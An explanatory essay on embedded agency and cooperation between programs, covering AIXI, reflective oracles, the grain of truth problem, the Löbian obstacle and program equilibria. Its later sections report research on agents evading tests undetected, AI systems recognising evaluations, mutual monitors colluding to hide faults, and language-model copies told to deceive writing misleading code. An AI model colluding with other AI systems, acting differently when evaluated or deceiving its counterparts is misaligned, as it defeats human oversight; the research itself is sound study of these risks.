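Every decision theory reverses its advice somewhere, such as when one option's expected utility overtakes another's, but the two options are then about equally good, so choosing between them makes little difference. In MacAskill's sequence, by contrast, the advantage of one-boxing would jump from −$1,000 to almost $1 million. The jump disappears if dependence comes in degrees, measured by the probability r that the prediction would change along with the agent's output. The advice then changes at r =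 0.001, where the options are equally good, much as it does with a predictor that is sometimes wrong.

This works if there is a fact about dependence that the agent is unsure of. If MacAskill is right that there is no such fact, r isn't the probability of anything. A defender could treat r as a subjective judgement, but two agents with the same evidence could then disagree about r without either being wrong.

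The disagreement is also about what "you" refers to. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* suggests that controlling a distant copy seems strange partly because we assume "you" refers to one physical instance of an algorithm. If "you" refers to the algorithm wherever it runs, nothing has to travel from one copy to the other. This reading makes the theory sound less magical, but one still has to decide which distant machines run the algorithm.

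### Starting from the boundary

Other accounts of agency don't require the agent to be a program. One of Garrabrant's Cartesian frames is a table with a row for each way the agent could be, a column for each way its environment could be, and a possible world in each cell. The agent can be a person, a firm or one half of a brain, and the same set of worlds can have many frames.

For example, one frame for Newcomb's problem has a row for each choice of boxes and a column for each possible content of box B, which matches the causal theorist's comparison. Another has a row for each policy and a single column for a reliable predictor, which matches the Env rule. Cartesian frames can describe both ways of dividing the problem in the same terms, but they don't determine which one an agent should use.

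What counts as input or output also depends on how a frame divides the world into agent and environment. An agent controls a fact if one of its options makes the fact true whatever the environment does and another makes it false whatever the environment does. It observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one when the fact is true and the other when it is false. No agent can both control and observe the same fact, because it could then make the fact false when it is true and true when it is false, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises for the agent that does the opposite of an announced prediction.

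*ACI#6* objects that frames rely on the idea of choosing, when it isn't clear what choosing means for an embedded agent. The post instead describes agents from the outside, using mutual information, a measure of how much we can learn about one thing from another. It asks how a boundary between agent and environment emerges and why individuals feel that they are choosing. It doesn't try to say what an agent should do, so it can't replace a decision theory.

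The researcher John Wentworth pictures the universe as one computation and draws a box around a finite piece of it. The piece is an agent if it takes in information, processes it and chooses an output that serves some goal. The box can have fuzzy edges. A person's input might begin at the eye or at the optic nerve, and her output includes whatever she treats as under her control when she plans, possibly her car while she drives. This definition keeps the idea of computation without requiring a labelled subroutine, but it relies on the notion of choice to identify the agent's outputs.

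One objection is that a box drawn at a single moment leaves out the learning that produced the agent, and that limited agents can at best improve over time. On this view, an agent is more like a flow through a fluid than a fixed circuit. Wentworth answers that one can study an agent without knowing how it arose, since people recognised that cats pursue goals long before anyone knew about evolution.

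Another possibility is that "agent" describes a way of modelling a system. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, gives the example of a slime mould that finds the shortest path through a maze. A control theorist can model it with feedback equations, a developmental biologist sees cells pursuing goals, and a cognitive scientist may deny that it is an agent. Hallgren argues that researchers in each field choose the model that best predicts what they want to predict.

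*Reducing Agents* also treats agency as a useful simplification, and shows how it can fail for a robot whose program is known. The robot fires a laser at anything blue, so an observer might conclude that it wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world. But if someone puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera, the robot fires at yellow objects and makes no attempt to remove the lens. An observer could predict this from the robot's code, but not from the supposed goal. That prediction works only because the hardware follows the code, and nobody has such code for a slime mould or a person.

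## Can a program reason about a world that contains it?

An embedded agent has to predict a world that includes the agent itself and perhaps others like it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, can't do this, because it isn't part of any of the worlds it considers.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI and its world take turns. AIXI outputs an action a, and the world returns a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. The hypotheses are all the programs that might be producing the percepts. At the start, a hypothesis ν has weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so simpler worlds get more weight. After a history h of actions and percepts, AIXI multiplies each weight by the probability that ν assigned to the percepts in h, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

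Suppose every percept is a fair coin toss under a 10-bit hypothesis and always heads under a 20-bit hypothesis. The fair-coin hypothesis starts with 1,024 times as much weight. Each head doubles the relative weight of the all-heads hypothesis, so the two have equal weight after ten heads in a row. After twenty, the all-heads hypothesis has 1,024 times as much weight as the fair-coin hypothesis.

AIXI's prediction is the weighted average of what its hypotheses predict:

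ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a).

It uses this prediction to work out the value of being at history h:

V(h) = max Σ ξ(e | h, a) [γₜ r + V(hae)].

The maximum runs over actions and the sum over percepts. γₜ is the weight given to a reward at step t, and hae is the history h followed by a and e. AIXI takes the action that attains the maximum, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step.

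If the true world is among the hypotheses, AIXI's predictions converge on the truth, and its total prediction error has an upper limit proportional to the length of the shortest program for that world.

### Why none of AIXI's hypotheses contains AIXI

No program can compute AIXI's predictions, for much the same reason that no program can predict every program. If a program could compute them, a computable world could run it at every step and return whichever of two percepts the program gave the lower probability. AIXI would have to learn to predict that world, but its predictions would be wrong at every step.

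The exact definition of AIXI also allows hypotheses whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI lies outside this wider class too. In a world that contains a copy of itself, AIXI would still act, but all its hypotheses would be false and nothing would guarantee that its predictions improve.

The problem remains even with more computing power. An agent with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program, but it can't in general predict another agent that has one.

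### The grain of truth problem

The same difficulty arises whenever learners try to predict each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever. Each player starts with probabilities for the other players' policies and revises them during play. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability to the policies the others actually use.

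But each player's real policy is a best response to her own beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates it with a small class for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy cooperates until a chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. If Row is sure that Column will start defecting in round 10, she does best to start in round 9, and that policy is in the class too. Two players with beliefs of this kind end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some round on. If we add tit for tat to the class, the best response may lie outside it.

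Adding the missing policies one at a time doesn't solve the problem. If Column adds Row's best policy to his hypotheses, his beliefs change, so his own best policy may change to one that is missing from Row's hypotheses. When Row adds that one, her best policy may change again. A solution has to be a class that already contains every policy this process would add. Until 2016, researchers had found such classes only for toy examples.

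### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, supplied the missing tool. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that takes a program M and a number p between 0 and 1, and reports whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle, even about itself. The rules for programs that always halt with 0 or 1 are:

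- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, and it may choose at random.

The last rule prevents paradoxes. Consider a program that finds out what it is likely to return and then returns the opposite:

```
def liar():
    return 1 - oracle(liar, 0.5)
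```

If the oracle always answered 1, `liar` would always return 0, and the correct answer would be 0. If it always answered 0, `liar` would always return 1, and the correct answer would be 1. The oracle can follow its rules only by answering 1 half the time. `liar` then returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to show that one oracle can follow these rules for every program at once. Any choice of probabilities for the oracle's answers determines how all the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which probabilities the rules allow. The theorem guarantees that at least one choice is allowed by the rules, given the behaviour it produces.

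### Two oracle agents play matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Row wins if the choices match, and Column wins if they differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If both players were deterministic programs that could predict each other, neither could settle on a choice, because whoever was going to lose would switch.

Suppose instead that both consult a reflective oracle, with 1 standing for heads:

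```
def row():
    return oracle(compare_row, 0.5)
```

The program `compare_row` returns 1 with probability (H − T + 1)/2, where H is Row's payoff from playing heads against Column's program and T is her payoff from playing tails. This probability is above one half exactly when heads gives her a higher average payoff. Column's program works the same way with his own payoffs. `compare_row` runs Column's program, but that program makes only one query and stops, so this doesn't start an endless chain of simulations.

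Let c be the probability that Column plays heads. Heads then pays Row c on average and tails pays her 1 − c, so `compare_row` returns 1 with probability c. If r is the probability that Row plays heads, Column's comparison returns 1 with probability 1 − r. The oracle's rules leave one possibility:

| Column's probability of heads | Row's choice | Column's choice in reply | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
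| More than ½ | Heads | Tails | No |
| Less than ½ | Tails | Heads | No |
| Exactly ½ | Heads half the time | Heads half the time | Yes |

Row must also play heads exactly half the time in the last row, because otherwise Column would have a single best reply. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to play heads half the time. Neither program uses a coin toss to choose its move, so the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

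Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in any finite game. The proof treats the other players as ordinary parts of the world program, so nobody has to list the players in advance.

However, the agents follow causal decision theory, so in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma they both defect and get 0, even if they are exact copies and predict each other as well as any program could.

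The oracle also determines which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose two drivers each choose the left or the right side of the road, and each gets 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. With one reflective oracle, both drivers choose left, and with another, both choose right. With a third, each chooses at random, so they end up on different sides half the time. Every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. The agents can learn what the others will do because the oracle has already fixed the equilibrium.

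### A class that contains its own learners

Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class of worlds contains every world that a coin-tossing program can compute with access to one fixed reflective oracle, including all the ordinary computable worlds.

They define a learner much like AIXI whose hypotheses are the worlds in this class. AIXI isn't computable partly because some programs never give an answer and no program can identify them all. The oracle assigns any missing probability to one of the possible outputs, in the same way for every program that consults it. A program with the oracle can therefore calculate the learner's predictions. It can also find the best action, as Row did, by using a single query to compare the values of two actions. This makes the learner a program with access to the oracle, so its hypotheses include worlds that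 contain the learner itself.

A program can approximate a reflective oracle but can't compute one exactly. Leike and colleagues describe a search that, at stage k, assigns provisional answers to the first k queries and checks them by running the programs concerned for k steps. If it can't extend the answers consistently, it changes earlier ones. The answers to any given query eventually converge, which makes the oracle limit-computable, but nobody can tell how close the current answer is. A reflective oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem, because the randomness in its answers obscures too much information.

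#### Why a learner can stay stuck

A grain of truth is enough for convergence if the players know which game they are repeating. If they have to learn the game as well, they can get stuck. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Row repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Column always plays heads, so Row wins two rounds in three. Column could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads, but he starts out believing that any departure from heads will very probably bring him a reward of 0 forever. He therefore keeps playing heads and never learns that this belief is false.

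Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The learner picks one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again, which makes it explore enough to correct such beliefs. Leike and colleagues show that if all players in a computable game learn this way, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1, even if the players don't know at first that anyone else exists. The players may still be wrong about situations that never arise.

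### Work since 2025

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and maximise expected reward. Their paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, supplies the missing proof. Leike and Taylor, two of the 2016 paper's three authors, also worked on it. In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds eventually choose heads about half the time, although their design doesn't require them to randomise.

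Earlier theorems had seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar had shown that no class of policies can have all of a certain list of reasonable properties. One of them is that for every randomising policy, the class contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions the randomising policy makes reasonably likely. The oracle class lacks this property because it contains a randomising policy that, at step t, uses the oracle to find which action the t-th program on a list of all programs will probably take, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, and at the step matching its position, it takes an action that the randomising policy never takes at that step.

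Wyeth and colleagues see a weakness in the assumption that all players use the same oracle. Limited agents must stop reasoning about each other at some point, and a reflective oracle is one model of where they stop, but "it is hard to see how" strangers would come to share one. They suggest that sharing an oracle may be more plausible for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An agent that uses an oracle only to predict itself and its world avoids the problem, because the world doesn't have to use the oracle.

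#### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI predicts percepts given its actions, but assigns no probabilities to the actions themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Hutter and a group of mostly Google researchers, replaces AIXI's worlds with "universes", each a single program that outputs both the agent's actions and its percepts.

The rule that favours short programs leads the agent to expect similar agents to act alike, even if it hasn't read their source code. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits. A universe with two copies needs those 1,000 bits and a short instruction to run the program twice, while a universe with two unrelated agents of the same size needs about 2,000 bits. The rule therefore gives the universe with copies nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight. Because the agent reasons evidentially, it cooperates with its copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The oracle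 agents of 2015 defect, although they can also predict a world that contains them.

The agents need an oracle here too. The paper adapts reflective oracles and introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about one weighted average over all universes, including those whose programs consult it. It doesn't assign made-up probabilities to programs that never produce an output, but every agent that uses it has to start with the same weights. Each agent can make only a limited number of queries per action, so it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

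The paper proves that such agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs. Those beliefs, which may be mistaken, include how its actions correlate with those of other agents. Reaching an equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities requires further conditions.

Another proposal, Self-AIXI, avoids planning by predicting its own later actions instead of searching for the best ones. It chooses its current action based on those predictions. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of policies that contains such an agent, but they leave open whether a technical condition holds. An earlier argument that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI depends on that condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that the condition fails for the standard weighting by program length. Its own convergence result does not need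 the condition, because the agents plan further and further ahead over time.

### The Löbian obstacle

These agents predict others by assigning probabilities. An agent that acts only on proofs has more trouble predicting others, even an improved version of itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which can approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

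Suppose an agent runs a power station and takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe. It considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule, also with PA. The natural argument for approval is:

1. The successor will take an action only if PA proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever PA proves safe is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can prove line 1 from the successor's code. Line 2 is the claim that □A → A holds whenever A states that some action is safe. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. The agent would therefore have to prove the safety of every action the successor might take, but a successor is meant to deal with situations that the agent can't analyse in advance. So the agent can't approve the successor by this argument, even though PA is sound and the successor is safe.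 Leaving itself switched on raises the same problem, since its later self also relies on PA.

Two FairBots can use Löb's theorem to cooperate because each is programmed to cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will. Their code therefore ensures that they cooperate if their mutual cooperation is provable, which is the implication the theorem requires. But proving that an action is safe doesn't change how a power station responds to it.

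Requiring a proof of safety for each modification, and accepting that the agent will miss some safe ones, doesn't solve the problem, because the agent in the example already follows this rule. It rejects almost every successor that reasons as it does, and those are the ones it has most reason to accept. A special rule for approving exact copies would be easy to add, but it wouldn't cover improved versions.

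The agent's designer also cannot add line 2 as an axiom. Suppose a system had an axiom that everything it proves is true, including what it proves using that axiom. The system would satisfy the assumption of Löb's theorem for every statement, so it would prove every statement, including that every action is safe.

#### Giving each successor a weaker system

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Suppose a program computes the world, and "safe" means that some recognisable disaster never happens in it. An agent that uses PA+1 knows that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. If PA proved that a dangerous action was safe, the disaster would still eventually happen, and PA could prove that too by running the world program up to that point. PA would then be inconsistent. So the agent can conclude that whatever PA proves safe is safe, and approve a successor that uses PA.

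In the same way, an agent that uses PA+10 can approve one that uses PA+9, and so on. But after ten handovers the successor uses plain PA and can't approve another by this method. Each agent is also a weaker reasoner than the one that built it, even though each handover is supposed to be an improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but considered them only a partial answer.

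#### Does the agent have to be a theorem prover?

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, but an agent can still be 99% confident that its successor's conclusions are true, and approve the successor because the expected benefit outweighs the risk.

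To that extent, the obstacle comes from modelling the agent as a theorem prover. But Armstrong didn't show that probabilistic agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility and study several versions of updateless decision theory.

People who want proofs also have a practical reason. An agent that rewrites itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious mistake each time, would make about a thousand serious mistakes on average. Confidence that is high enough for approving one successor may therefore be far too low for approving a long series of them. The need for more reliable approvals would remain even if Löb's theorem were false.

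## What remains when agents can read each other only in part?

An agent that approves its own successor at least has the successor's exact code. Two strangers in a Prisoner's Dilemma seldom know each other that well. The programs that cooperate in a program game rely on four assumptions:

- Each program receives the exact text of the other, not a summary or a sample of its behaviour.
- Both owners are honest, so the text they disclose is the program they submitted.
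- The machine runs that text, with no later edits or faults.
- Each program has enough time to analyse what it reads.

Cooperation can fail if any of these assumptions is false. If Column can disclose the text of CliqueBot but run a program that always defects, he gets 3 against an opponent who believes the disclosure, so Row has no reason to use a program that relies on the disclosed text. If DupocBot has too little time to find a proof that its opponent will cooperate, it defects.

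Barasz and colleagues admit that their programs are "often very far from efficient" and warn against thinking of them as people. A person or a company has no source code to hand over, and philosophers dispute which program, if any, a physical system runs. Theorems about programs therefore don't apply directly to people or companies.

A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, describe it exactly. But in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out that if two networks read each other's weights, at least one must take as many input numbers as it has weights. Most successful networks have far more weights than input numbers.

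### Acting on a belief about the opponent

Agents more often have only partial knowledge of each other. Someone may be able to question an AI model without seeing its weights, or two models may know only that the same company built them. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. Both players know a fixed list of possible programs. After each player submits one, each program receives a probability for every program on the list, and these probabilities depend on which program the opponent submitted.

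DupocBot needs a new rule for using a belief. Duclaux and colleagues have it consider each candidate separately and add up the probabilities of those it can prove would cooperate. It cooperates if the total reaches a set level, which they call its caution:

```
def cautious_dupoc_bot(belief, me, k, caution):
    total = 0
    for candidate, probability in belief:
        if provable_within(k, "candidate cooperates with me"):
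            total = total + probability
    return "C" if total >= caution else "D"
```

The proof concerns what the candidate would do if it knew for certain which program it faced. Suppose instead that its belief assigns 70% probability to DupocBot and 30% to DefectBot. The candidate cooperates if its caution is 0.5 and defects if its caution is 0.8. When it cooperates, it is no longer unexploitable, because the opponent may turn out to be DefectBot, whose owner then gets 3.

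### When players can change their behaviour undetected

Some beliefs are useless for supporting cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if she can always change what her program does without changing what the opponent's program believes about it. More exactly, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, there must be another program that takes that action when it receives that belief, and that gives the opponent's program the same belief about her as the first.

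They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the base game. (The theorem covers equilibria in which neither player randomizes.) The proof is short:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, and Row's takes action a while Column's takes action b.
2. Let x be Row's best reply to b in the base game. Row can switch to a program that takes action x and looks the same to Column's program.
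3. Column's program receives the same belief as before, so it still takes action b.
4. Row can't gain by switching, because the programs were in equilibrium. So a was already a best reply to b.
5. The same argument applies to Column, so a and b form a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

In the other direction, if a and b form a Nash equilibrium, two programs that always take those actions are in program equilibrium.

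In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome that remains, even if only one player has undetectable deviations. By steps 1 to 4, she defects in every such equilibrium. Her opponent would get −1 by cooperating, and he can always get at least 0 by submitting a program that always defects, so he defects too.

When programs read each other's full code, no player can deviate undetected, because every change to a program changes what the opponent reads. If Column's program can only test Row's on certain inputs, without reading its code, Row can change how her program behaves on all other inputs without being detected. Tests therefore deter her only if her program can't distinguish a test from the real game. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

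### Eight programs under full transparency

The theorem doesn't determine how much information is enough for cooperation, so Duclaux and colleagues studied this by computation. They used the payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and −1 and a list of eight programs. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The others simulate the opponent against simple programs:

- TitForTatBot does whatever the opponent does against CooperateBot.
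- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent.

They first let the programs read each other in full and allowed players to choose among the programs at random. The game then has 21 extreme equilibria, which are the corner points of the set of equilibria. Every other equilibrium is a mixture of some of them. They fall into three groups:

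| Extreme equilibria | Probability that both cooperate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. In one of them, both players choose CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot one third. A player who switches to DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, which averages 2, so she gains nothing. If CooperateBot were any more common, she would gain by switching. TitForTatBot can't fully replace DupocBot, because OBot exploits TitForTatBot.

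Duclaux and colleagues then simulated replicator dynamics to see which equilibrium a population would reach. In these dynamics, programs meet at random, and a program becomes more common when it earns more than average. All 1,000 populations, each with a random starting mix, reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all of them, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived alongside it in 955.

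### How much transparency does cooperation need?

Duclaux and colleagues varied the information available to each program by spreading its belief about its opponent over programs that resemble the real one. They measured resemblance behaviourally, by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and syntactically, by counting the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average, so it is 0 if the signal carries no information and 1 if it identifies the opponent.

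They tested transparency in steps of 0.01. The table gives the lowest level at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists:

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but so is full cooperation, and every simulated population reaches full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle without settling and both players cooperate about a fifth of the time.

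The last row follows from the design. Unless transparency is complete, every belief gives DefectBot some probability, so a program that requires certainty before it trusts another can never reach that certainty. The other rows are more informative, but they depend on the list of programs. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the full-transparency analysis with lists of seven, ten and twelve programs and found the same three probabilities of mutual cooperation each time. With the list of ten, which included a program designed to defect only against DupocBot, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation, compared with all of them for the other lists.

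The thresholds also depend on an unproved assumption. The outcomes of DupocBot's matches with DBot and EBot depend on the unsolved bounded consistency problem, because DupocBot would have to prove that one of its own searches fails. Duclaux and colleagues assume that no such proof fits within DupocBot's length limit. When they assumed the opposite, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation under full transparency. But with partial transparency there was no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria appeared at some low levels of transparency, disappeared, and came back at higher ones.

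Cooperation between agents can be undesirable. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe have them check one another's work, but two systems may both do better if they hide each other's faults. Mutual cooperation is then collusion, and Duclaux and colleagues conclude that it matters how much such systems can learn about each other.

### Cooperating with whoever looks similar

A program may need even less than a list of probabilities. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues give each program a single number, a noisy measure of how different the two programs are. This number might come from a mediator, or the programs might infer it from their common origin.

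In their simplest example, each player chooses a threshold θ, and her program cooperates if the score it receives is at most θ. The score is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If Row chooses 0.5 and Column chooses 0.75, the distance is 0.25. Row's program then cooperates if its random number is at most 0.25, which has probability 1/4, and Column's cooperates if its number is at most 0.5, which has probability 1/2.

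If both choose 1, both always cooperate and get 2. Suppose Row lowers her threshold by a small amount s. The distance is now s, which has two effects:

- Row's program cooperates if s plus its random number is at most 1 − s, which has probability 1 − 2s.
- Column's program cooperates if s plus its random number is at most 1, which has probability 1 − s.

Row gains 3 when Column's program cooperates and loses 1 when her own does, so she expects 3(1 − s) − (1 − 2s) = 2 − s. She gains 2s by defecting more often but loses 3s because Column's program also defects more often. Larger reductions in her threshold don't help either, and raising it only makes Column's program cooperate less. So it is an equilibrium for both players to set a threshold of 1.

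Any equal thresholds between 0 and 1 are also in equilibrium, and so are any two thresholds of 0 or less, which make both programs always defect. Players who want to cooperate still have to choose the same threshold. If Row chooses 1 and Column chooses 0.5, Row's program cooperates half the time and Column's never does, so Row gets −0.5 on average and Column gets 1.5.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. Every outcome that gives each player at least her minimax payoff is an equilibrium outcome under some score that takes only the values 0 and 1. But the proof uses a score designed for that outcome. The score is 0 if the opponent submitted the agreed program and 1 otherwise. In effect, whoever computes the score does the program comparison that CliqueBot does itself.

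More natural scores support fewer outcomes, which makes it easier for players to agree on one. Suppose the score treats the players alike, it rates copies as at least as similar as any other pair, and players learn little about their opponent from a high score. In symmetric games where each payoff is a sum of separate terms for the two players' actions, such as this Prisoner's Dilemma, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on pays both players equally, because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. This excludes outcomes in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only 60% of the time.

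#### Can learners find these equilibria?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues tested this with neural networks in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each action is a function, and the closer a player's function is to a target, the more she cooperates. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect fully. The researchers trained the two networks in turn, each to improve its reply to the other.

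In 26 runs that started from random networks, the players generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperation is hard to start because neither network gains by changing first. Cooperating only with similar opponents is the best reply to an opponent that does the same, but defecting is better against one that ignores the score.

The researchers then tried pretraining each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. In the end, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

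Learners had already run into the same trouble under full transparency. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues report a 2020 experiment by Adrian Hutter with programs modelled on the ε-grounded FairBot. Learners failed to reach cooperation if they only improved their reply to the current opponent, but succeeded if they also took into account how the opponent would learn from them.

### Programs made of adjustable numbers

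Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study learning with simpler programs. Each player chooses a number θ, and each program's probability of cooperating depends on both numbers:

p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and p₂ = σ(θ₂ + γθ₁).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability and equals one half at 0. The constant γ, called the coupling, sets how strongly each program responds to the other player's number. If γ is 0, the programs do not respond to each other.

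Suppose each player repeatedly changes her own number by a small step in whichever direction raises her payoff. Row's expected payoff is 3p₂ − p₁. When she raises θ₁ slightly, p₁ rises at the rate p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂ rises at the rate γp₂(1 − p₂), so her payoff changes at the rate

3γp₂(1 − p₂) − p₁(1 − p₁).

If both numbers start at 0, both probabilities are one half and the rate is (3γ − 1)/4, which is positive if γ is above 1/3. Selfish learners who start near the midpoint move towards cooperation above that threshold and towards defection below it.

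With these payoffs, the threshold is 1/3 whenever the two numbers are equal, because p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) are then the same. In other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold can vary even when the numbers are equal. If the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, the formula of Todorov and colleagues gives 1/4 near full defection, 3/7 at the midpoint and 2/3 near full cooperation.

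A cooperative end point reached by small steps isn't always an equilibrium. Suppose the coupling γ is 0.7 and the numbers must lie between −5 and 5. Learners who start with equal numbers climb to 5 and get almost exactly 2 each. But if Row jumps from 5 to −4.5, her program cooperates only 27% of the time while Column's still cooperates 86% of the time, and her payoff rises to 2.32. Row would never find this gain by small steps, because she would have to cross a range where her payoff is lower. Todorov and colleagues found a similar gap at the same coupling with the other payoffs. At a coupling of 1.5, full cooperation passed their test and was an equilibrium.

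In this model, the rules of the game fix γ, so the players don't choose how responsive their programs are. Todorov and colleagues relax this by adding a small neural network and letting the learners adjust the coupling as well. When the programs started out responding strongly to each other, learning led to high total payoffs. When neither player's number initially had any direct effect on either program, the learners did not reliably reach cooperation. Selfish learners may therefore never find the settings that make programs of this form cooperate, even though such settings exist.

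### Language models as readers and writers of programs

A language model can predict an opponent's behaviour from its code, without running the code or finding a proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes using language models this way, as "approximate interpreters" of other agents' programs. The prediction can be wrong, so a program that relies on it lacks the guarantee that a sound proof system gives FairBot.

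Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how often such guesses are right. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked twelve language models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated, then ran the programs to check. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct. It still got 84.2% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Most of the other models did much better when told to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40.2% to 79.7%. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge.

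These are 2025 results, and later models may be more accurate. The test is easier than a program game in two ways. The opponent in the question always cooperates, so the model never has to reason about a program that is reasoning about it. Nobody wrote the 239 programs to mislead a reader, whereas a player who wants to exploit a language model can look for code that the model misjudges.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the language model Kimi K2 write the programs. Two copies of the model met ten times. At every meeting, each wrote a program that received the other's code and then played ten rounds of a game. Before writing the next program, each copy saw the other's previous code and the results so far. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can pick up coins at each other's expense. The researchers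 told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

Copies of every type generally earned the most against partners with the cooperative instructions. The deceptive and purely selfish copies exploited those partners, but only moderately. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies. In its classification, the deceptive copies tried to exploit their partners most often and were the only ones that often wrote code mainly to mislead.

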